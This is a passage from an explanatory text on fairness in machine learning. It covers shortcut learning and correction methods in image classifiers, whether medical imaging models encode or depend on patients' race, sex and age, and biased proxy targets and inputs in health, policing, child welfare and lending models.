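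| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered accuracy by one percentage point overall and by 11 points for people wearing both, but raised it by 26 points for the worst-performing group. A developer who cares most about that group should still remove the input.

Khani and Liang found a harder trade-off when they deleted identity terms such as "gay" from online comments. The largest accuracy gap between identity groups shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones. Among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless ones but fell by 40 points for toxic ones. Some of that loss may reflect biased labels, since human raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

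Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed information about hair colour, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0 to 33.3 percent.

More training data reduces these effects because fewer inputs go unseen. If labelled data are scarce, a developer can use the model with the spurious feature to label many new examples, then train a second model on them without the feature. On the lipstick task, with 50,000 unlabelled photographs, this brought overall accuracy back to 83.2 percent and kept accuracy for the worst group at 58.7 percent.

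### Which corrections work when data are scarce?

Delzer and Bender's 2026 study compared five ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. One of them, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever group has the largest errors. P-ClArC finds and removes the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.

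Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If only a watermark has changed, for instance, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The table shows results averaged over all nine datasets, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them. Average group accuracy weights the four groups in each dataset equally.

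| Method | Group labels needed for the correction | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 22% | 65% |
| DFR | A sample of images | 36% | 69% |
| Group DRO | All images | 48% | 71% |
| P-ClArC | A sample of images | 48% | 75% |
| RR-ClArC | A sample of images | 61% | 79% |
| CFKD | None, but needs a teacher | 63% | 84% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. They ran DFR without the held-out data that its developers recommend, and applied Group DRO to finished networks, although it normally guides training from the start. Bender also helped develop CFKD. On one version of the tissue data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2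 percent, and the researchers could not explain why.

CFKD avoids group labels but still requires a lot of expert work. The study generated four altered images for each original, so an expert would have had to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000.

The other methods need group labels, which are often hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with a tool that clusters images by what influenced the network's predictions, but got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond-hair task. When RR-ClArC used the tool's labels, the follicle network performed slightly worse on its worst group than it did with no correction.

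Choosing the best version of a network was not easy even with correct labels. In every dataset except the follicle one, the validation set had only two images from each minority group, so a version could look good by getting both right by chance. The ranking may also not apply widely, because the datasets were small, all the networks were ResNet-18s, and each dataset had only one intended spurious feature.

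Some methods said to work without group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* tested two such methods, Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, without any group labels. On records of heart patients, both did substantially worse for the worst-performing group than ordinary training did. The paper also proves that improving results for known groups can leave an unknown group no better off than ordinary training would, or even worse off. A hospital that corrects its model for men and women could therefore still fail patients who have not yet had a drain.

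## Does a model that can detect race or sex use it?

A patient's race, sex or age can act as a shortcut, as drains, wires and markers did in the hospital examples. Networks trained only to find disease often hold enough information to identify all three of these patient traits. A network can hold this information without using it in its predictions, but many researchers have treated its presence as a warning of bias.

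This section distinguishes between encoding, dependence and the group gap. A model encodes an attribute such as race or sex if someone can read it from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers (called features) that a network computes from an image just before making a prediction. Its predictions depend on the attribute if they get worse when someone removes that information. The group gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure, such as the false-negative rate.

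### A network with two features

Suppose a network reduces each chest X-ray to two numbers and predicts illness when their sum is above 2. The patients are invented.

| Patient | First number | Second number | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ill man | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy woman | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ill woman | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Ill woman, faint signs | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |

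The last column is 2 for every man and −2 for every woman, so anyone who has the two numbers can identify a patient's sex without error. But the network's predictions do not depend on sex, because they use only the sum of the two numbers. Replacing both numbers with their average would remove the difference in the last column and leave each sum unchanged.

The model still has a gap between groups, because it misses ill women with faint signs. If 30 percent of ill women and no ill men have faint signs, the false-negative rate is 30 percent for women and zero for men. Averaging the two numbers would not help these women, because their sums would still be 1.

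If a network gave the first number twice the weight of the second, it would score every man 2 points higher than an equally ill woman, so its predictions would depend on sex. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with coloured shapes. Two features may be enough to sort the shapes by both colour and outline, even if colour doesn't help tell the outlines apart.

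### Probes, residualisation and group comparisons

To measure encoding, researchers freeze a trained network so that its features no longer change. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from those features. They usually report the probe's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One way to measure dependence is residualisation, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They fitted a linear regression that predicts each patient's features *x* from the attribute *a*, and subtracted the predicted part:

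$$\tilde x=x-\hat x(a),\qquad \text{dependence}=\text{AUC}(x)-\text{AUC}(\tilde x)$$

For sex, the researchers subtracted one fixed list of numbers from every man's features and another from every woman's, so that the two groups had nearly the same average. They then trained a new disease classifier on what remained and measured the dependence as the resulting drop in AUC.

A researcher can measure the gap between groups by comparing error rates at a chosen threshold or by computing a separate AUC within each group. The two methods can produce very different results.

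### Reading race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. The networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

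The team could not find the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at best. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole image. The networks also predicted race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Race may be harder to detect in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race poorly. The race predictions also transferred badly between institutions and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

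Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues had already reported, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), that disease classifiers were more likely to miss illness in under-served groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues combined this with their finding that models can recognise race, and concluded that models appear to use that ability in ways that lead to different health outcomes. They had not tested this conclusion, and they acknowledged that their work established no new disparity.

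Their main networks had been trained to predict race, so the results show what the images contain. Glocker and colleagues compared probes on several networks to find out what a disease network learns. For the three racial groups they studied, probes on a disease network had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. Probes on a network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, and probes on a network with random weights had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75. Neither of these last two networks was trained on X-rays, so neither can have learned a racial shortcut for diagnosing disease. A successful probe therefore does not show whether a network uses an attribute, although a failed probe is good evidence that it does not.

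*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a probe of one chest X-ray model identified patients' demographics more accurately than three experienced radiologists did on the same 480 images.

### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They trained one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 groups of settings and three random starting points. One task was to predict "No Finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. A false positive on that task means an ill patient is labelled disease-free, so the team compared false-positive rates there and false-negative rates on the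 other three tasks.

The gaps were largest between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, at up to 30 percentage points. For each task and grouping, the team checked whether the networks that encoded the attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rose in a perfectly straight line with the strength of the encoding.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
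|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but they do not prove that encoding caused the gaps. The networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that strengthens encoding could separately widen the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

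### Changing the encoding on purpose

A better test is to change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and see whether the gap changes too. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave each network a second task, predicting the patient's age or race. During training, they multiplied this task's corrections to the shared part of the network by a chosen number. With a positive number, the network was trained to encode the attribute more strongly, and with a negative one, less strongly. They trained five networks for each of 25 numbers, then measured how strongly each network encoded the attribute and how unfair it was.

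For age, they defined unfairness as how steeply a network's error rates changed with patient age. The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, with signs set so that a positive number means stronger encoding went with more unfairness.

| Task and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs; age | Original: patients with the condition 3 years older on average | 0.22 |
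| Fluid around the lungs; age | Altered: 11 years older | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs; age | Altered: ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart; race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne; age | Original: patients with acne 19 years younger | 0.18 (not significant) |

The first three rows are a check on the test itself. Brown and colleagues left out some of the training images to strengthen or remove the link between age and disease. The correlation rose when they strengthened the link and fell when they removed it, as it should. The result for race is 0.469 before rounding. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

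Encoding alone was a poor guide to unfairness. Among networks whose age estimates were off by about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6 percent per decade of patient age in those trained on balanced data, and by 47 percent in those trained on the altered data with an 11-year age difference.

The acne network was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, and it encoded age strongly. Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older skin or poorer labels for some patients. But the acne correlation was almost as large as the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, and it narrowly missed statistical significance, so it would be safer to call the result inconclusive.

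The method shows whether a shortcut is present in the training set-up, but does not measure how much harm it does. It also requires retraining many networks and having a record of each patient's age or race.

### Strong encoding, little dependence

Kim and colleagues studied foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They froze six of these models and trained simple classifiers on their features to detect ten conditions in 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. They then removed 24 patient attributes one at a time.

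| Attribute removed | Encoding (AUC) | Dependence (AUC lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded heart failure less strongly than sex or race, but removing it reduced accuracy far more. Heart failure causes an enlarged heart and fluid buildup, which are both visible on an X-ray. The strength of the link between an attribute and a condition in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in how much the models depended on the attribute. The models encoded age strongly, and age was linked to several of the conditions. Removing it reduced accuracy by 0.012.

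*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar result for privacy. On the CheXpert X-rays, how strongly a model encoded a patient's age, race or sex was unrelated to how vulnerable that patient was to a leak of private information.

Kim and colleagues also measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups. The gap averaged 0.069 across nine models, 30 to 75 times the accuracy lost by removing race. Removing race from the six main models narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, widened it to 0.079.

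The "30 to 75 times" figure is less decisive than it sounds. It divides a difference between groups by a loss of overall accuracy, which measure different things. The difference is also between the best and worst of four groups for each condition, so chance variation in the smaller groups inflates it. When Kim and colleagues averaged each group's AUC over the conditions, the four groups were much closer, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

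Differences between the groups of patients can also produce a gap in error rates. In MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues found that a network wrongly gave an all-clear to 25 percent of Black patients with a finding on their X-ray, compared with 19 percent of white patients. When they resampled the test images so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the figures were 21 and 20 percent. This suggests that much of the gap came from the mix of patients, though the Black patients at that hospital would still have received false all-clears more often. Resampling barely changed a second gap, in CheXpert, where the network missed fluid around the lungs in 29 percent of affected Black patients and 23 percent of affected white patients before resampling, and in 28 and 22 percent after.

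### Do the studies conflict?

The results look contradictory, but the three main studies made different comparisons.

| | Yang and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Trained for each task | Trained for each task | Frozen, with a new classifier |
| Comparison | Networks that encode one attribute to different degrees | The same, with encoding changed on purpose | Different attributes in the same networks |
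| Gap measured by | Error rates | Error rates | Mainly AUC within each group |
| Testing | Training hospital and five other datasets | One dataset for each task | One hospital, with a limited check on a second dataset |

Yang and colleagues asked whether networks that encode age more strongly have larger gaps between age groups. Kim and colleagues asked whether the attributes that networks encode most strongly are also the ones that matter most for accuracy. The answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second. Brown and colleagues' results are consistent with both answers. Encoding and unfairness rose together within some tasks, but when the training data changed, the same level of encoding went with very different levels of unfairness.

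The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a fifth of patients belong to Group B, and that 30 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B are ill. Scores are normally distributed, and ill patients score on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than healthy ones. Because illness is rarer in Group B, the model lowers every score in that group by 0.3 standard deviations. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of Group A's healthy and ill patients. The table shows the effect of removing the adjustment.

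| | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| AUC within each group | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Ill patients missed, Group A | 23% | 23% |
| Ill patients missed, Group B | 33% | 23% |
| False alarms, Group B | 15% | 23% |

The model's dependence on group membership is only 0.002 by Kim and colleagues' measure, close to their average for race. Yet the adjustment makes the model miss an extra tenth of the ill patients in Group B. The AUC within each group does not change, because lowering every score in a group by the same amount keeps the patients in the same order.

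Residualisation makes this kind of change because it subtracts the same numbers from everyone in a group. It cannot narrow a gap in AUC unless retraining the classifier has some further effect. The racial gap in AUC unsurprisingly stayed at about 0.07, but this does not show whether removing race would have changed how often the models missed disease in each group. Kim and colleagues found racial gaps in false-positive rates of around 0.14 to 0.17, but they tested the effect of removing race on AUC.

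Residualisation also leaves some information about sex and race in the features. A small neural network could still predict sex from the residualised features with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. A simple classifier cannot use this information, but a more flexible one might.

A result for a frozen model may not hold once a developer fine-tunes the model. Sharma (2026) tested this in *Shortcut or Overlap?* on eye photographs from PAPILA, a small dataset in which patients with the eye disease glaucoma are older than the healthy people. Fine-tuning a foundation model left its AUC for glaucoma almost unchanged, at about 0.83. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset with a weaker link between age and glaucoma, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

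Sharma's study also shows that frozen models can depend heavily on demographic information. Removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09 on PAPILA, compared with 0.013 to 0.026 on chest X-rays. This drop has two possible explanations. The model may treat older-looking eyes as diseased because the patients in the data are older, or glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes real signs of disease.

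To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each diseased eye with a healthy one from a person of similar age and repeated the removal. Age no longer predicted the diagnosis within the pairs, so a loss that came from the link between age and diagnosis should disappear, while a loss from removing real disease signs should remain. The loss disappeared on PAPILA. The evidence is limited because there were only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, and the test can miss effects smaller than about 0.005.

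Sharma calls this use of age a shortcut and a fairness problem, since the model may flag healthy older people. That judgement is disputable, because glaucoma is more common in older people and a doctor would consider a patient's age. Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" only for uses of an attribute that affect fairness without considerably improving performance.

### Is removing demographic information a good remedy?

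Removing group information from a network's features can work well at the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang and colleagues tried DANN, which penalises a network whenever a second classifier can tell a patient's group from the network's features, and Group DRO, one of the methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison. In ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart, false-negative rates differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some networks trained with DANN or Group DRO closed this gap and kept a similar AUC.

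For "No Finding", networks with smaller age gaps in error rates tended to have larger age gaps in calibration, as one would expect from the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. The correlation was −0.85.

The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals, which is a problem of distribution shift rather than fairness overfitting. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In detecting fluid around the lungs, networks with small gaps between age groups in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. In detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and only weakly positive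 in three more.

A network trained on CheXpert had almost the same false-positive rate for "No Finding" in men and women. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, which left women more likely than men to receive a false all-clear.

A developer with data from only one hospital may do better to choose the model that encodes the attribute least than the one with the smallest gap. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, the networks that encoded least in Boston had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN did best among the training methods. These are average results, so they don't guarantee fairness at any particular hospital.

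Removing all demographic information can create new gaps when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose again that 30 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B are ill. If the features look the same in both groups, any classifier that uses only those features must flag the same share of each. Even if it were otherwise perfect and flagged 25 percent of each group, it would miss a sixth of the ill patients in Group A and wrongly flag about 6 percent of the healthy people in Group B. More generally, the groups' error rates *e* and rates of disease π must satisfy

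$$e_A+e_B\ge|\pi_A-\pi_B|$$

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of removal with a more limited version, which makes the features look the same for ill people in both groups and, separately, for healthy people in both groups. The share of ill people can still differ between groups. If the match is exact, both groups have the same error rates.

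They tested both versions on five sets of tabular records and two chest X-ray tasks, after deleting half the positive cases from one group to widen the difference in base rates. The table shows the gap in error rates for four of the seven.

| Data | Ordinary training | All group information removed | Removed separately for each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (tabular records) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
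| Adult (US income records) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-rays) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Trying to remove everything widened the gap in four of the seven cases and narrowed it in the other three, including both X-ray tasks. The limited version narrowed the gap in six cases. On the Dutch records, trying to remove everything also cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71, while the limited version lowered it only to 0.89.

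The X-ray results are consistent with DANN's success in Yang and colleagues' study, because information about the patient's group was not completely removed in either case. For fluid in the lungs, a probe could still predict the group with an AUC of 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier removal methods may have helped because their removal was incomplete. Networks often encode more about a patient's group than the task requires, and weakening that encoding can help even if erasing it would do harm.

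The limited version generally conflicts with calibration within each group, and it can hide real differences between patients. If ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, making the groups look the same causes the same features to stand for different levels of severity in each group.

Developers can weaken a model's encoding of race and sex even if they have no record of either for their patients. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped the training images, which made demographic features harder to learn. On chest X-rays, this reduced differences in error rates by 22 percent between the sexes, 14 percent between age groups and 5 percent between racial groups. The small effect for race is consistent with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that models can still detect race in severely degraded images.

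Developers should therefore not aim for a model in which a probe finds no trace of race or sex. Sex is a real risk factor for some diseases, such as breast cancer, and a model that did not use it would make worse predictions. When two models are about equally accurate and have similar gaps between groups, it is reasonable to prefer the one that encodes less about race and sex. A hospital that adopts either model still needs to compare how often it misses disease in each group of its own patients, and to check again after any fine-tuning.

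## What happens when the system is given the wrong target or the wrong inputs?

A hospital needs records of who was ill to check how often a model misses disease. Illness, crime and fraud are hard to record fully, so developers often train models to predict medical bills, arrests or past investigations instead. A model can predict these accurately for every group and still skew decisions, because they are poor proxies for actual illness, crime or fraud. Developers also have to decide which inputs a model may use, including whether to allow race or sex.

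### Medical costs as a proxy for need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. They compared its scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race.

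At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

The tool was good at what its makers had built it to do, which was to predict a patient's total medical costs over the coming year. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The tool was therefore roughly calibrated for cost, but not for illness:

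$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid\text{score, Black}]\approx\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid\text{score, white}]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{illnesses}\mid\text{score, Black}]>\mathbb{E}[\text{illnesses}\mid\text{score, white}]$$

Both can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may still struggle to get transport, time off work or child care. They also suggest that distrust and doctors' attitudes play a part, citing a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the tool as "competently predicting the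 wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026).

### How much did a better target help?

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it comes from a simulation that did not retrain the tool. The study's researchers compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

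The simulation used patients' actual later illnesses, which no model could know in advance, and it never moved a sick white patient above the threshold. The 46.5 percent figure indicates the size of the disparity, but it is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of target directly by training three new models in the same way, again without race as an input. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

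| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured more of the illness but less of the spending. The tool's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, where, by one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

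Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues count this as a small correction, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

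Cost was an understandable target because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and the whole industry used similar targets. A count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of who would benefit from extra care. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* that a target needs a clinical justification, not just convenience or ease of prediction. The hospital study supports this, since measuring how accurately the system predicted costs did not reveal the problem.

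### Child protection, arrests and fraud

Ease of prediction also decided the target of a child-welfare system in Latin America. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit of the system that their organisation, Eticas, completed in 2020 but the commissioning bodies never published. The system scores 3.9 million children and is meant to find those whose rights are at risk, but it predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. According to the audit, the model could predict this target better than the other candidates, though another candidate was closer to the harm.

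The model predicted separations with an AUC of 0.94. But many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. A caseworker who follows the scores will therefore look first at children who resemble past cases. The model labelled citizen children as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. The auditors suspect that it overlooks migrant children, many of whom lack a national identity number and so may be missing from the records. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a separate measure of harm in each group.

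Criminal justice tools have a similar problem with arrest data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that courts and prisons in the UK and elsewhere commonly use tools that predict rearrest, and that the best model is right just under 70 percent of the time. Many evaluators call such tools racially unbiased because people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same prediction, but this test assumes that an arrest record means the same thing for everyone.

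In fraud detection, the target is often the result of past investigations. Amsterdam's Smart Check predicted which welfare applications staff would consider worth investigating. A model trained on this kind of target can learn whom investigators tend to suspect, and its training data has no outcomes for people they never examined.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Adding an informative input usually helps a model predict its target. But if the target is a biased proxy, the same input can make the model worse at predicting the outcome the proxy stands for.

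Suppose two areas each have 100 residents. In each, 50 people commit an offence every year and the other 50 never do. Police arrest 60 percent of offenders each year in the heavily policed area and 20 percent in the other, and they never arrest an innocent person. The table tracks the people who have not been arrested by the end of the first year.

| People with no past arrest | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
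|---|---|---|
| Total | 70 | 90 |
| Will offend next year | 20 (29%) | 40 (44%) |
| Will be arrested next year | 12 (17%) | 8 (9%) |

A model that predicts arrests and uses area as an input will rate people from the heavily policed area as about twice as risky, even though they are less likely to offend. Without area as an input, it gives everyone in the table the same score of 12.5 percent. That is still far too low as an estimate of offending, but it is closer on average and no longer ranks the areas in the wrong order.

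Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general rule for this. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy the model predicts, *X* the existing inputs and *Z* the extra one. If *Z* enters the model's prediction as a simple added term, leaving it out reduces the squared error on the true outcome whenever

$$\operatorname{sign}\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]=-\operatorname{sign}\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)]$$

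Developers should drop an input if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with higher values of the proxy but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps.

Developers rarely have data on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Leaving out the area improved predictions of offending if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, but made predictions worse if they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. This supports Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's point that a model can become less accurate at predicting rearrest without becoming less accurate at predicting crime, but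 arrest records alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

The health programme allowed a better test because its data include illness as well as cost. Researchers trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. One used all 150 inputs, and the other left out past costs and demographics, including race. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Because the researchers removed the costs and demographics together, the result does not show how much removing each contributed.

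Inputs can also reflect how much care people get. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are common in the records of people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for those who rarely do. Measuring devices can also skew the inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, have different errors in different racial groups. A model that uses their readings can pass those errors on.

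### Should a lender know an applicant's sex?

Even with a sound target, the law may bar an input that would make predictions more accurate. Suppose equal numbers of men and women with a career gap apply to a bank for loans, and 20 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women default. A model with no information about applicants' sex gives everyone with a gap a 14 percent risk. This overstates the women's risk by 6 percentage points and understates the men's by the same amount, and adding more records would not correct these errors.

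Danks and London, who note this conflict between legal and statistical standards, also consider a case in which sex matters only as a proxy for a trait that would be acceptable to use but is hard to measure. In the loan example, such a trait could explain the gap. Suppose 5 percent of people who stopped work to care for family default, compared with 25 percent of people who lost their jobs. If 85 percent of the women and 25 percent of the men stopped work to care for family, and the rest lost their jobs, then 8 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men default.

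The table shows what happens to 200 women and 200 men if the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 percent.

| What the model knows | Women approved | Men approved | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap only | 0 | 0 | None |
| Career gap and sex | 200 | 0 | 16 (8%) |
| Career gap and reason | 170 | 50 | 11 (5%) |

Adding sex as an input helps the women, but the system then refuses 50 men who took time off to care for family and are good risks. Recording why applicants stopped work leads to more loans and fewer defaults than recording their sex. However, applicants may lie about the reason, and checking could be expensive or intrusive. Danks and London leave open whether it is then acceptable to use sex instead.

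### How proxies restore excluded information

When a bank leaves sex out of its records, other inputs can stand in for it, just as a postcode can stand in for race. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes, for example, that a person's choice of words may reveal their gender.

Suppose the bank records neither sex nor the reason for the gap, but records whether the applicant's last job was part-time. Among applicants with a gap, 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men worked part-time, and within each sex, working hours are unrelated to repayment. The model will still learn to use working hours. Most part-time workers with a gap are women, so their default rate is 10.4 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for full-time workers.

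The average prediction is now 11.8 percent for women and 16.2 percent for men. The model has recovered 36 percent of the 12-point difference between the sexes. If two groups are the same size and a proxy identifies the right group for a share *q* of each, the share of the difference it recovers is

$$(2q-1)^2$$

A model that combines many weak clues and guesses sex correctly 95 percent of the time would recover 81 percent of the difference.

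Predicting risk by group is more accurate on average, but it harms people who are unusual for their group. A woman who worked full-time is given a risk of 17.6 percent, when the true figure for women like her is 8 percent. She was better off when the model gave everyone 14 percent.

The developers of the child-welfare system deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risks, with a disparity ratio of 1.0 compared with 0.78 for other children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right that leaving the attribute out made this disparity harder to monitor. But their conclusion that removing protected attributes produces only confusion or opacity is too strong, because they do not report what the disparity would have been with the attribute included.

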